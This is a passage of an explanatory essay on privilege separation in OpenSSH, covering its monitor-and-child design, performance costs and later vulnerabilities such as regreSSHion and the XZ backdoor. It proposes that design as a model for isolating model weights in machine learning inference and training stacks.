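# Privilege separation in OpenSSH and Chrome as models for splitting machine learning stacks

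## Why one bug in a machine learning stack can expose the weights

Privilege separation means running one program as several parts with different rights, so that a bug in one part does not give an attacker the rights of another. Usually a small part holds a secret or a power, such as a cryptographic key or the right to open any file. A larger part handles untrusted input and has to request whatever it needs from the small one. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from OpenSSH and Chrome. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote servers, and its developers divided it in 2002. Google released its web browser Chrome in 2008 with the separation already in place.

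The same approach is worth trying with machine learning systems because the files that hold a model's weights are valuable. A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the documentation of an open-source program for serving language models, gives roughly 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion weights, or two bytes per weight. The software that runs the model must hold all the weights in memory, and much other software tends to run where it can access the same memory.

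### Processes, memory and the kernel

A process is a running program and the memory it uses. The operating system gives each process its own address space, a private numbering of memory. When code in one process reads address 5,000, the processor uses a table to find the corresponding physical memory. In another process, the same address corresponds to different physical memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, maintains these tables and has full rights over the machine. An ordinary process makes a system call to request that the kernel open a file or send data over the network, and the kernel checks the process's rights before carrying out the request.

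In a sandbox, the kernel or some other enforcer refuses nearly all such requests from a process. Code inside can run any computation on the data it has, but it cannot open other files or contact anyone. Sandboxing applies the rule of least privilege, which gives each part only the rights its job requires. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, lists this rule among the measures for the lowest of five security levels, the one meant to stop amateurs. The rule is elementary, but it is much harder to apply inside a single large program.

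Memory protection separates processes from one another but provides almost no separation within a process. All the code in a process shares one table of addresses, and the processor treats an instruction from an image library the same as one from the code that multiplies matrices.

Suppose a server holds a key in memory and decodes an image whose header specifies more pixels than the file contains. If the decoder doesn't check the size, it reads past the end of the image into adjacent memory, which may contain the key. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, worked this way. A client sent a short message with a false length, and the server returned up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory. A bug that lets an attacker *write* past the end is worse, because the attacker can often use it to run their own code. That code has all of the process's privileges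 and can search its entire address space.

Weights in use sit in the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. Ordinary read instructions normally can't reach that memory, so the weights are protected from some careless reads. They are hardly protected from an attacker who controls the process that loaded them, because code injected into that process can copy them back with a library call, just as the process itself can. Any process with permission to read the weights file can also get them from disk.

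Security engineers call everything that can expose a secret in this way, including hardware, the trusted computing base. Its software part, the trusted code base for short, is all the code that must work correctly to keep the secret safe, including libraries, drivers and the kernel. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, part of the documentation for BlindLlama, a project for private AI services, calls a component trusted if a bug in it could harm the application. The label doesn't mean that the component is secure. For an ordinary AI service in the cloud, the document lists everything from the hardware and the hypervisor (the layer that lets several virtual machines share one physical machine) up to the application itself.

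### One request to a model

When a user uploads a photograph of a letter and asks for a summary, a web server receives and parses the request. A tokenizer turns the question into a list of integers by looking up pieces of text in a fixed vocabulary. An image decoder turns the compressed photograph into pixels. None of these components needs the weights, but all of them work directly on bytes that a stranger chose. In vLLM, they all run in one process, the API server.

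The request then goes to a scheduler, which picks the requests that the GPUs will work on next and tracks the memory that holds intermediate results. The scheduler needs lengths and counts, but not the weights. For the photograph, a vision model with its own weights converts the pixels into a form that the language model can use. Each GPU has a worker process that loads the language model's weights and runs the forward pass. This calculation produces logits, which are scores for every possible next token. The system picks a token from the logits and repeats the calculation for the next one. The API server turns the resulting integers back into text.

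The GPU driver sits below the worker, setting up memory and passing commands to the hardware. It doesn't need to read the values of the weights, but part of it runs inside the kernel with access to nearly everything, so it belongs to the trusted code base.

In its example of a machine with four GPUs, vLLM runs six processes: one API server, one engine core containing the scheduler, and four workers. Only the workers need the weights. mstar's *Architecture* describes another inference server with much the same layout, in which an API server tokenizes text and loads media while each GPU has its own worker. Both servers already have process boundaries that could be used to separate privileges.

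The stated purpose of vLLM's processes is to separate concerns and maximize throughput, and they are not yet security boundaries. If all six run under the same user account, an attacker who takes over the API server can open the weight file. The layout also varies between installations. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, an unofficial reading of the code, reports that the scheduler and the code that runs the model share one process when there is a single engine, which puts any scheduler bug in the same process as the weights.

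Workers also process hostile data. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes how offsets, shapes and block sizes in a model file become memory addresses and loop limits in fast native code, in vLLM and several similar programs. A file can pass the parser even when two of its fields, each valid alone, contradict each other. A company that serves only its own model can vouch for the file, but its workers still compute on tokens, pixels and settings supplied by outsiders.

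Splitting a large model across workers does little to protect its weights, because every worker runs the same code. When the 810-gigabyte model is spread over sixteen GPUs, each worker holds only about 50 gigabytes, but an exploit that works on one will probably work on the other fifteen.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many times over, and more of the cycle touches the weights.

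| Stage | What it does in one step | Relation to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Reads a batch of documents and tokenizes them | Runs beside them |
| Forward pass | Computes the model's predictions for the batch | Needs them |
| Loss | Compares the predictions with the true next tokens and produces one number | Needs only the logits and the right answers |
| Backward pass | Computes the gradient: how a small change in each weight would alter the loss | Needs them |
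| Optimizer | Changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss | Needs them and overwrites them |
| Logging | Records the loss, the speed and any errors | Runs beside them |

The simplest optimizer replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient for that weight and *η* is a small step size. Most optimizers in use also keep running averages of past gradients, which are a large part of why full fine-tuning (further training of every weight) needs so much memory. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.25 terabytes of GPU memory for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, about four times the size of the weights alone. No single GPU has that much memory, so the work is split across GPUs that must exchange data at every step. One standard exchange, AllGather, collects pieces from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the whole. When the pieces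 are weights, the communication library handles weights too, though it does no arithmetic that depends on what they mean.

The data loader and the logger are the obvious candidates for removal, and an ordinary training process imports both as libraries. Lee and colleagues list the software around them: Linux, the GPU drivers, Nvidia's CUDA and NCCL libraries, a training library such as PyTorch, a framework such as Ray for spreading work over many machines, data pipelines and monitoring tools. They consider vulnerabilities in a trusted base of this size almost certain. They also point to supply chain attacks, in which someone plants hostile code in a package that others install, and cite a count of more than 88,000 in 2022. They are concerned with keeping the customer's training data secret, but their argument applies fairly directly to weights, because the same software has access to both.

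Outsiders can reach an inference server more easily than a trainer. They can send the server as many requests as the service allows and watch the answers. To reach a trainer, they have to get a poisoned document into the data or a poisoned package into the software, and they may never see an error message. This makes attacks on training slower and less certain, but it isn't a reliable defense against an opponent with years to work.

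### The attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state backs them with infrastructure and access that it has built up over decades. According to RAND, even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently. Current best practice at frontier AI companies does not meet Security Level 5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a statement from the non-profit project behind the standard.

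An attacker like this does not have to get in through software. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Privilege separation does nothing about most of them, but it can help when the attacker exploits a bug.

For those cases the defender has to assume that the attacker holds zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The attacker can afford many of them. RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so the full budget would cover 400 at the top price, if that many suitable ones were for sale. Zero-days can also stay secret for years. RAND cites a 2017 study in which the median time between an exploit developer's discovery of a vulnerability and its discovery by an outsider was five years. States can also get zero-days without buying them. Chinese law, for example, requires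 finders to disclose vulnerabilities to the state before they inform the maker. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days.

Attackers are still finding new vulnerabilities to exploit. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Of the 90, 39 were in desktop and mobile operating systems, on which every process boundary depends, and about 35% of the 90 were errors in handling memory. The count includes only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, and the best-resourced attackers are presumably the hardest to detect. Charrier and colleagues, who work at Google, expect AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities for both attackers and defenders, but it is uncertain which side will gain more.

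An attacker with many zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with a few. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two with one who has 50, and warns that the larger stock can defeat software monitoring and modest layering of defences. This looks like a serious objection to privilege separation, because if dividing a program means that a thief needs two exploits instead of one, it would hardly hinder someone with 50.

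An exploit works only against the code that contains the bug. Fifty exploits for image decoders and web servers are useless against a small program that includes neither, as long as the attacker cannot break the program itself or the kernel beneath it. Security therefore depends on how much code an attacker can still attack after compromising the outer part. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, the exposed code is itself the weakness and the particular bug is "just a detail". From its third security level upward, RAND therefore wants code with access to the weights to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little external code as possible. Thiergart and colleagues would confine all such code to isolated networks that they call Weight Enclaves.

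### Four questions for a divided program

Whether a division achieves this depends on particulars, and four questions bring them out.

The secret to protect in a machine learning stack is the model's weights, which can take up a terabyte and are needed for every token. A server's login key, by contrast, is small and is used briefly, when a connection opens.

In an inference server, hostile input mainly reaches the web server, the tokenizer and the image decoder. If that code can run separately from the code that holds the weights, the split removes the most exposed part of the trusted code base. It removes less if the code that needs the weights also has to parse untrusted input.

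The two parts still have to exchange messages across the boundary, and an attacker who controls the outer part can forge any message it sends. A request to sign one short value is easy to check, but a stream of tensors, the large arrays of numbers on which these models compute, is harder. Anything the inner part sends back may also reveal some of the secret.

Lost speed is the easiest drawback of splitting a stack to measure, but developers also spend months on the work and have to give up features. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Security Level 5 facilities built on rigorous partitioning and says that proven technology is enough to build them now. These facilities would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

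## OpenSSH: how the server was divided and what it cost

OpenSSH encrypts remote logins with a protocol called SSH. Until 2002, its server program, sshd, started a new process for each connection and ran it as root, the Unix account that can read every file and control every process. That process parsed network data, including compressed data and key exchange messages, from people who had not yet given a password. An attacker who could exploit a bug in this code gained control of the whole machine.

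Dropping root after the login would not have stopped attacks on the login itself, and the server still needed root afterwards. During a long session, the client and server replace their encryption keys, and each time the server must prove its identity again with the machine's private host key. Users can also request new terminals, which only root can create.

In March 2002, Niels Provos announced privilege separation for OpenSSH in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*. He had worked on it with Markus Friedl. OpenSSH 3.3 turned it on by default that June, as Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* (2002) reported. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) give the full design in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. Root privileges stay available for the whole session, but the code that reads from the network no longer has them.

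### One login, step by step

When a connection arrives, sshd forks, so the kernel copies the process and both copies continue from the same point. The new copy keeps root privileges and becomes the monitor for this connection. It sets up a pair of connected sockets as a private channel, then forks again to create the unprivileged child, which Provos and colleagues call the slave.

The child gives up its rights before it starts reading from the network. It first uses the chroot system call to make an empty directory the root of its file system, so that it can no longer name any file outside that directory. It then switches to a user and group identity that nothing else on the machine uses. It has to call chroot before switching because only root can call it. OpenSSH ships with a directory called /var/empty and an account called sshd for this purpose.

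The child can run most of the SSH protocol alone, but some steps need files or keys that it can't reach. Client and server agree on an encryption key using the Diffie-Hellman method, which starts from a set of large public numbers. The server keeps suitable sets in a file, so the child requests one from the monitor. The two sides then exchange values from which each can compute the same secret, while an eavesdropper can't. Next the child computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything the two sides have exchanged, and sends it to the monitor, which signs it with the host key. The client checks the signature against the server's public key to make sure that nobody between them is impersonating the server.

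From here on, both sides encrypt their messages. The client sends a user name, and the child passes it to the monitor, which looks it up in the password database, stores it and reports whether it is valid. If the name is invalid, the protocol continues, but every login attempt fails. The client then sends a password, which the child forwards to the monitor. The monitor reports whether the password is correct and keeps a record of the result, so an attacker who has captured the child gains nothing by falsely reporting a successful login.

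### The table of permitted requests

Each message from the child starts with its length and a number for the type of request. The monitor looks this number up in a table, where each row names the function that handles the request and carries flags that restrict its use. These are the main rows before login, for version 2 of the SSH protocol:

| Request | What the monitor does | When the monitor accepts it |
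|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the key exchange | Picks a suitable set from its file | At the start, once |
| Signature | Signs a hash with the host key | At the start, once |
| User lookup | Checks whether this user may log in | After the key exchange, once |
| Password check | Compares the password with the database | After the user lookup |
| Public key lookup | Checks whether this key may log the user in | After the user lookup |
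| Signature check | Verifies that the client holds the matching private key | After the user lookup |

The monitor works as a finite-state machine. It is always in one of a fixed set of states, moves between them by fixed rules, and accepts only the requests that are valid in its current state. An attacker who takes over the child at the start can't test passwords immediately, because the monitor will accept only the first two requests. They also can't collect signatures by repeating the signing request. After login, the monitor uses a different, shorter table of valid requests.

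If the child sends a request that the current state doesn't permit, the monitor terminates. Each connection has its own monitor, so the attacker loses only their own connection. A correct child never sends such a request, so the monitor needs no code for recovering from one. *Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003), a library for dividing other Unix servers in much the same way, follows a similar rule. On any error the privileged process exits, and the program can perform no more privileged operations.

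### Three types of request

Provos and colleagues call most of these exchanges informational requests. The child needs an answer that takes privileges to obtain, and the monitor sends back only that answer. Some logins use a challenge, a fresh value to which the user must give the right response. The monitor creates and remembers the challenge, because if the child supplied both the challenge and the response, an attacker could replay an old pair.

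A capability request returns access to one particular thing. On Unix, this access is a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file or device. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device as root, makes the user its owner and passes the open descriptor over the socket. The kernel adds the descriptor to the child's list of open files, so the child can use that terminal but gains no right to open another.

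The third type, change of identity, was much harder to build than the other two. It happens at login, when the child should take on the user's rights. Unix lets only root switch a process to another user, but the child gave up root before it read its first byte.

### A signature, but never the key

No request in either table returns the host key. The child needs only signatures made with the key, and a signature doesn't reveal the key. Brumley and Song (2004), describing *Privtrans*, a tool that divides C programs automatically, explain that a permission check would not be enough, because a program that passes the check and reads the key then has it in memory, where a later exploit can find it. In OpenSSH the key stays in the monitor's address space, so an attacker who captures the child may get a signature but can't copy the key and impersonate the server for years.

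The signature is still of some use to an attacker, because the monitor can't check what a hash represents and signs whatever the child supplies. Sun Microsystems' *Sun's Alternative "Privilege Separation" for OpenSSH* (2008) criticised the design for this, calling the monitor an oracle that would sign anything. Marchenko and Karp's *Structuring Protocol Implementations to Protect Sensitive Data* works out the attack. The attacker connects to the real server and takes over the child. Meanwhile, they intercept a client that is trying to reach the same server and run a key exchange with it. They send the hash of the exchange with the client to the monitor through the captured child, then pass the signature to the client, which accepts them as the server.

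MIT CSAIL's course notes, *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, call this only slightly worrying, because each signature works for only one connection. Marchenko and Karp take it more seriously and add a second weakness. The child computes the encryption key for its session, so an attacker who sits between client and server and takes control of the child can decrypt everything the user sends, including the password. They inferred both attacks from the protocol and the code but did not carry them out.

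Sun's engineers avoided the oracle by having the monitor produce the material that it signs when the two sides renew their keys. But they left the first key exchange and the whole login undivided, with full privileges, so any stranger could still attack that code. Marchenko and Karp divided the server further. An extra process computes the server's secret value for the key exchange and the hash, and the monitor signs only hashes from that process. Each hash includes fresh randomness from the server, so the signature is useless in any other session. A session takes four processes instead of two, but they found no significant increase in login time. When they divided the encryption library OpenSSL in the same way, a busy web server completed just under 30% fewer new connections per second, and 60% fewer when it could reuse cached sessions.

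### Moving a live session to a new process

Since the child can't switch to the user's identity, the monitor replaces it. The child sends its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor then forks a new child, which briefly has root, switches to the user's identity and continues the session from the saved state, with no change visible to the client.

Provos and colleagues call the export of state "messy". Encryption keys, message counters and unread network data are simple enough to pack into a message, but compression state is harder to move. The zlib library compresses the connection as one continuous stream and refers back to earlier data, so the server can't restart compression halfway through. Zlib's records are also full of pointers (memory addresses), which work only if the data sit at the same addresses in the new process.

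To preserve zlib's state when one child process replaces another, OpenSSH gives zlib its own memory allocator, which takes space from a region that the child shares with the monitor. When the child exits, the data remain in the monitor at the same addresses, and the next child inherits them. The allocator's records of used and free space would have vanished with the old child, so they are kept in a second shared region, and a function rebuilds the second region's own records. The monitor never interprets the state it passes on, so if an attacker has corrupted it, the damage occurs in the new child, which has only the rights of the user who has just logged in.

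Kilpatrick decided against a shared allocator for his library because it would have added a lot of trusted code and introduced a new class of security problems. According to MIT CSAIL, OpenSSH's developers removed their shared allocator in 2016, by which time they considered compression before login undesirable for cryptographic reasons. The allocator was complex and had contained bugs.

A design with three processes would have avoided the transfer. The first child would continue to encrypt and decrypt after the login, and the monitor would start a second child with the user's identity to run the shell. All traffic between the shell and the network would pass through the first child. Provos and colleagues rejected this design mainly because they saw little security benefit in it. In the design they chose, a logged-in attacker who exploits a bug in the encryption code can run commands as the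 user they logged in as, which they can normally do anyway. They conceded that a third process may help on a server that restricts which commands a user may run. They weighed that benefit against an additional process for every login, the work of synchronizing three processes, and extra copying of all the data.

### What the division cost

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 (2%) of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 for the monitor and the code that packs and unpacks messages. Many of the changes wrap an existing function call, such as the one that checks a password, so that with separation enabled it sends a request to the monitor and waits for the reply. Before they could split the program, they also had to clean up the interfaces between several of its parts, and they thought this cleanup improved the code.

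Users lost very little. On systems that lacked the necessary kind of shared memory, administrators had to turn compression off. To measure speed, Provos and colleagues timed logins and the transfer of a 10-megabyte file on a 1.13 GHz laptop:

| Test | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Login, uncompressed | 0.767 s ± 0.011 | 0.774 s ± 0.010 |
| Login, compressed | 0.775 s ± 0.007 | 0.777 s ± 0.007 |
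| 10 MB transfer, uncompressed | 1.989 s ± 0.022 | 1.994 s ± 0.014 |
| 10 MB transfer, compressed | 4.229 s ± 0.037 | 4.243 s ± 0.041 |

All four differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the measurements don't establish that the division costs any time at all.

Crossing the boundary does take time. Kilpatrick measured about 30 microseconds for each privileged call through his library, and opening a file that way took almost twenty times as long as opening it directly. Checking a password took only 6% longer, because that check is slow to begin with. His divided FTP server could serve about 5% fewer clients, 217 instead of 229, although the 229 figure varied by 20 between runs.

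OpenSSH avoids this overhead because bulk data never crosses the boundary between the child and the monitor. The few messages that cross it during a login carry a hash, a name or a password. The file travels between the network and the child without passing through the monitor. Sending the 10 megabytes through the monitor in 4-kilobyte pieces would have required some 2,500 crossings. At Kilpatrick's rate, they would take about 75 milliseconds, excluding copying time, compared with the 5 milliseconds in the table.

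### Five old bugs and a count of lines

To test the design, Provos and colleagues went through five known vulnerabilities, each of which had let attackers become root:

| Bug | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that checks network packets | Anyone |
| Memory error in zlib | Anyone |
| Error in challenge-response login | Anyone |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels within a session | Logged-in users |
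| Error in passing on Kerberos login tickets | Logged-in users |

In the divided server, all five bugs are in the child process. An attacker who exploits one of the first three without logging in controls a process with no privileges, and a logged-in user who exploits either of the others gains no new rights. Separation therefore limits the damage even from the zlib bug, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.

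The Kerberos and challenge-response bugs are better evidence than the other three, because designers can easily fit a design to bugs they already know. OpenSSH's list of past vulnerabilities dates the Kerberos bug to April 2002 and the challenge-response bug to 26 June, both after the first announcement of the divided server. The official advisory on the challenge-response bug named privilege separation as a solution.

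Provos and colleagues also estimated the benefit for bugs not yet found. They counted 25,980 lines of code in the server and its libraries, of which 17,589, or 67.7%, run without privileges. (The count is well below 44,000, presumably because OpenSSH's source also includes client programs.) For OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share is about 75%. If bugs are spread evenly over the lines, two thirds of future bugs will not lead to root. This is a rough estimate, which they call a "back of the envelope analysis".

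The five bugs don't show whether the assumption holds. If each bug had a 67.7% chance of falling on the unprivileged side, all five would do so about 14% of the time, which is not rare enough to rule out an even spread. The five are also a selection, since OpenSSH's list contains other flaws from those years, including a way to bypass authentication in an unreleased development version and a weakness in restricting logins by network address. Both are errors in deciding who may log in, which is the monitor's job. If the monitor decides wrongly, the attacker gets in, however carefully the rest of the program has been divided.

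Most of the code that parses arbitrary bytes from strangers moved to the child. Such code offers more chances for exploitation than code that receives a few fixed messages, so the division is probably better than the line count suggests. But much of the complicated login code stayed with the monitor. Sun's engineers pointed out that the monitor still reads the files listing each user's permitted keys and calls PAM, the system's collection of exchangeable login modules. A bug in either is as dangerous as it was before the split. They also counted about 20 request types and thought the messages for logging in were no simpler than those of SSH itself. The line count leaves out PAM, so the privileged share is larger than a third on systems that use it.

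The count also leaves out the kernel. Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel's system calls were secure, in which case the child can't interfere with other sessions or create files. But an attacker who has captured the child and has a kernel exploit can use those calls to become root. In the mailing-list reply *Re: PrivSep*, the OpenSSH developer Miller (2007) said that the split would not protect a server against such an attacker, though it did reduce the risk a little because a captured child can reach less of the system. A captured child could also open new network connections from inside the machine. In 2011 Miller proposed a patch to put the child in a sandbox that would restrict both its system calls and its network connections.

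## OpenSSH: the vulnerabilities found since the split

In 2003, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not lead to root, and there are now more than twenty years of bug reports to compare with that estimate. OpenSSH publishes a list of its security flaws. Many concern the client, the file-copying tools or settings that didn't work as documented, and far fewer concern the server's privilege separation. The table sorts the main ones by location and gives their numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

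| Where the flaw lay | Flaws | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Child, before login | Double free (CVE-2023-25136); signal race in Red Hat's version (CVE-2024-6409) | A process with almost no rights |
| Child, after login | Memory corruption with one cipher (CVE-2013-4548) | Rights the user already had |
| Monitor, reachable only from a captured child | False login (CVE-2006-5794); two errors in PAM requests (CVE-2015-6563 and CVE-2015-6564); shared memory (CVE-2016-10012) | Another user's account or root, after a first exploit |
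| Privileged code, reachable from the network | regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387); password bypass (CVE-2026-123158) | Root, or accounts that should accept no password |
| A library loaded into the whole server | XZ backdoor (CVE-2024-3094) | Root |

Well under two thirds of these flaws were in the child, but the list is a poor test of the estimate. Developers may fix a memory error in an unprivileged process as an ordinary bug, and researchers who want root spend their time on the monitor. In addition, four of the entries are errors in the separation itself, which would have been no use to an attacker against an undivided server because taking over that server already gave root.

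### Bugs that the child contained

In September 2003, OpenSSH's developers warned of several bugs in new code for the PAM login modules. According to their advisory, an outsider could exploit at least one of them, but only in a non-standard configuration with privilege separation turned off.

Anyone who could connect to an OpenSSH server could trigger the double free of 2023. A program frees a block of memory when it has finished using it. If it frees the same block twice, the allocator may later assign that block to two parts of the program at once, and an attacker who controls what one part writes can then corrupt the other. The bug appeared in version 9.1 and was fixed in 9.2. The developers did not believe it was exploitable, and they noted that it occurred in the unprivileged child process, which by then also ran in a sandbox on most major platforms.

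The security company JFrog triggered the bug, and its *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation* reports that the child process then tried to make a system call that was not on the sandbox's permitted list, so the kernel killed it. A careful attacker would avoid forbidden calls, so the crash doesn't prove that the bug was harmless, but it does mean that a working exploit would have had to continue from inside the sandbox.

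The 2013 cipher bug affected the process that serves a user after login, so on an ordinary server the attacker gained almost nothing. The developers warned that the bug might let users who were restricted to certain commands escape the restriction. Provos and colleagues had seen a use for a third process only in the case of such users.

### Errors in the monitor's checks

The monitor's first known flaw, found in 2006, let a compromised child process make the monitor accept a login that had not succeeded. According to OpenSSH, an attacker would first have needed a way to take over the child, and nobody knew of one at the time.

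Moritz Jodeit found two more errors in 2015, both in requests that the monitor handles only on systems with PAM. One was that the monitor started the PAM login with a user name sent by the child process, although it had already stored the name from its own lookup. An attacker who controlled the child process and had an ordinary account could have the monitor look up the victim's name, then start the PAM login with their own name and password. PAM would approve the password, and the monitor would open a session under the victim's account. The fix was to use the stored name.

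In Jodeit's other bug, the child could ask the monitor to release its PAM data earlier than the developers had expected, and the monitor would then keep using the freed memory. The table of permitted requests is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the developers have anticipated every order in which requests might arrive.

The third failure involved the memory that the child and the monitor shared so that compression could continue after the move to a new process. According to the release notes for version 7.4, some compilers removed a bounds check from the code that managed this memory. A C compiler may delete a check if the rules of the language imply that it can never fail, even if the programmer added it to catch errors. The shared memory was also accessible when compression before login was off, as it had been by default for more than ten years. An attacker who controlled the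 child could therefore have attacked the monitor through a feature that almost nobody used. The developers removed both compression before login and the shared memory from the server.

The same release fixed a possible leak in the opposite direction. While sshd read its host keys, the allocator could move a growing block of memory and leave a copy of part of a key at the old address. The child, forked from that process, could have inherited the copy. The developers saw no such leak with keys of normal size, but keeping the key out of the child had come to depend on whether the allocator cleared the old memory.

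A process can also pass rights to another by oversight. sshd can run an outside program to find out which keys a user may log in with, and it should run that program with limited rights. OpenSSH reports that sshd versions 6.2 to 8.7 ran the program under the account chosen for it but left it in the groups that sshd had started with.

PAM has continued to cause confusion about user names. According to OpenSSH (2026), version 10.1 added a check that the user name had not changed while the PAM modules ran, since otherwise sshd could log in a different user from the one PAM had approved. A later change on the 10.2 branch brought back a related problem. If a module changed the name between two login messages, PAM and the rest of sshd's privileged code could end up with different user names. The developers fixed this in 10.3, eleven years after Jodeit's report.

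### regreSSHion

In July 2024, the security company Qualys published a monitor bug that, unlike all those described so far, attackers could exploit without first taking control of the child process. Qualys named it regreSSHion because it was a regression of CVE-2006-5051, a flaw the developers had fixed and then reintroduced.

sshd allows a limited time for logging in, by default 120 seconds. The monitor sets an alarm for this, since a captured child could simply ignore its own. When the time runs out, the kernel interrupts the monitor wherever it happens to be and makes it run a short function called a signal handler. In the affected versions, the handler wrote a line to the system log and ended the process.

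The handler was dangerous because it wrote a log line. On most Linux systems, the C library is glibc, whose logging function may call the memory allocator. The allocator updates its lists of free blocks in several steps. If the alarm arrives during an update, the handler can call the allocator while the lists are inconsistent. That call can place new data over other data, and an attacker who has prepared the surrounding memory can use the overlap to take control of the process. OpenBSD, the operating system on which OpenSSH is mainly developed, was safe because its handler used a logging function that the OpenBSD project had designed for use in signal handlers.

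Mark Dowd reported the original flaw in 2006. In October 2020, a developer revising the logging code removed the line that kept the unsafe call out of the signal handler. The developers had known about this mistake for fourteen years, and the code was in the most carefully watched part of the program. The error shipped in version 8.5 and remained through 9.7. Red Hat's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2024-6387* (2024), confirms the link to the 2006 bug.

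The attack also had to make the monitor use its allocator at the right moment. Qualys did this with public keys, because the monitor has to parse each key a client offers before accepting or rejecting it. Qualys sent keys that arranged the memory as the exploit required. It held back the last byte of the final message until just before the deadline, so that the alarm would go off while the server was processing the key.

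The alarm has to arrive within a very short interval, so Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average. The server allowed up to 100 connections that had not yet logged in and cut each one off after 120 seconds, so 10,000 attempts took 100 rounds of two minutes, or between three and four hours. The exploit also had to guess where glibc was in memory. On the 32-bit Debian system that Qualys attacked, the guess was right about half the time, so getting root took six to eight hours on average. On the much older OpenSSH 3.4, which allowed only ten such connections for ten minutes each, Qualys's version of the attack took about a week.

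When OpenSSH's developers published the fix, they thought an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one. On those systems, the library can be loaded at far more memory addresses. The attack also fills the log with thousands of failed logins. If the defenders were not watching, that would matter little to an attacker with months to spend and many IP addresses to connect from.

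Version 9.8 fixed this by moving the log message out of the handler. The listener, the process that waits for new connections, writes it instead as part of its ordinary work. For older versions, OpenSSH offered the temporary remedy of switching off the time limit, although attackers could then block the server more easily by leaving connections open.

A week after Qualys's announcement, the security researcher known as Solar Designer described a similar race condition, CVE-2024-6409, in the OpenSSH packages shipped with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Red Hat had added auditing code to a function that runs when sshd exits, and the signal handler in the unprivileged child called that function. An attacker who won the race would therefore have gained control of a confined process instead of root. Solar Designer warned that the bug still mattered because, on a particular system, it might be easier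 to exploit than the one Qualys announced.

Separation was therefore very effective against one of these two bugs and useless against the other. The monitor's exposed code turned out to include an alarm, a log message and a key parser as well as the table of requests.

### The XZ backdoor

The XZ backdoor got into the privileged process without any bug in OpenSSH. XZ is a set of file compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system, though OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years submitting useful changes to XZ and became one of its maintainers. XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained the backdoor. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like damaged test data, and the script that extracted it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository.

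The liblzma library reached sshd through a patch. Most Linux distributions start their services with systemd, which can wait for a service to report that it is ready. Debian, Fedora and some others had patched sshd to send this report, which is a few bytes long, using systemd's library. That library used liblzma to compress log files, so when sshd started, the system loaded liblzma too.

Before a program's main function begins, the component that loads its libraries may call small functions in them that pick the fastest version of a routine for the processor. The backdoor replaced one of these functions and used it to redirect the function sshd uses to check RSA signatures. The attacker could then connect with a certificate that contained an encrypted command in place of part of the key. The backdoor ran the command if it was signed with the attacker's own key. For all other connections,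 it passed the data to the real function, so a scan from outside would not have detected it.

The monitor checks these signatures, so the attacker's command ran in the monitor, as root, before any login. The attacker didn't have to take over the child or forge a request, because the monitor normally calls the replaced function when checking a signature.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his machine used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than before. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. The affected packages had mainly reached test and development versions of the distributions.

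The zlib bug of 2002 was also in a compression library, but privilege separation contained it because the unprivileged child process handled the hostile data. Malicious code doesn't need hostile data to trigger it and runs in every process that loads it. The line count of 2003 measured how much code ran with privileges, but the relevant measure for deliberate sabotage is all the code loaded into the privileged process, including functions that the process never calls.

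The developers responded in version 9.8 by writing their own short routine for reporting to systemd, so distributions no longer needed the library. This closed one route but doesn't help with the libraries that sshd does need, such as the one for cryptography.

### Sandboxes and separate programs

Over the same period, the developers restricted the child process further and made the privileged programs smaller. They began in 2011 with the sandbox Miller had proposed, which became part of version 5.9. On Linux, it uses a kernel feature called seccomp, which checks every system call a process makes against a list. JFrog found that the list permits about 40 of the several hundred calls Linux offers. The child can read and write over connections that are already open, and it can request more memory, but not memory it could run new code from. Trying to open a file returns an error, and any call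 not on the list ends the process. Other operating systems have their own mechanisms, and JFrog counted seven versions of the sandbox in all.

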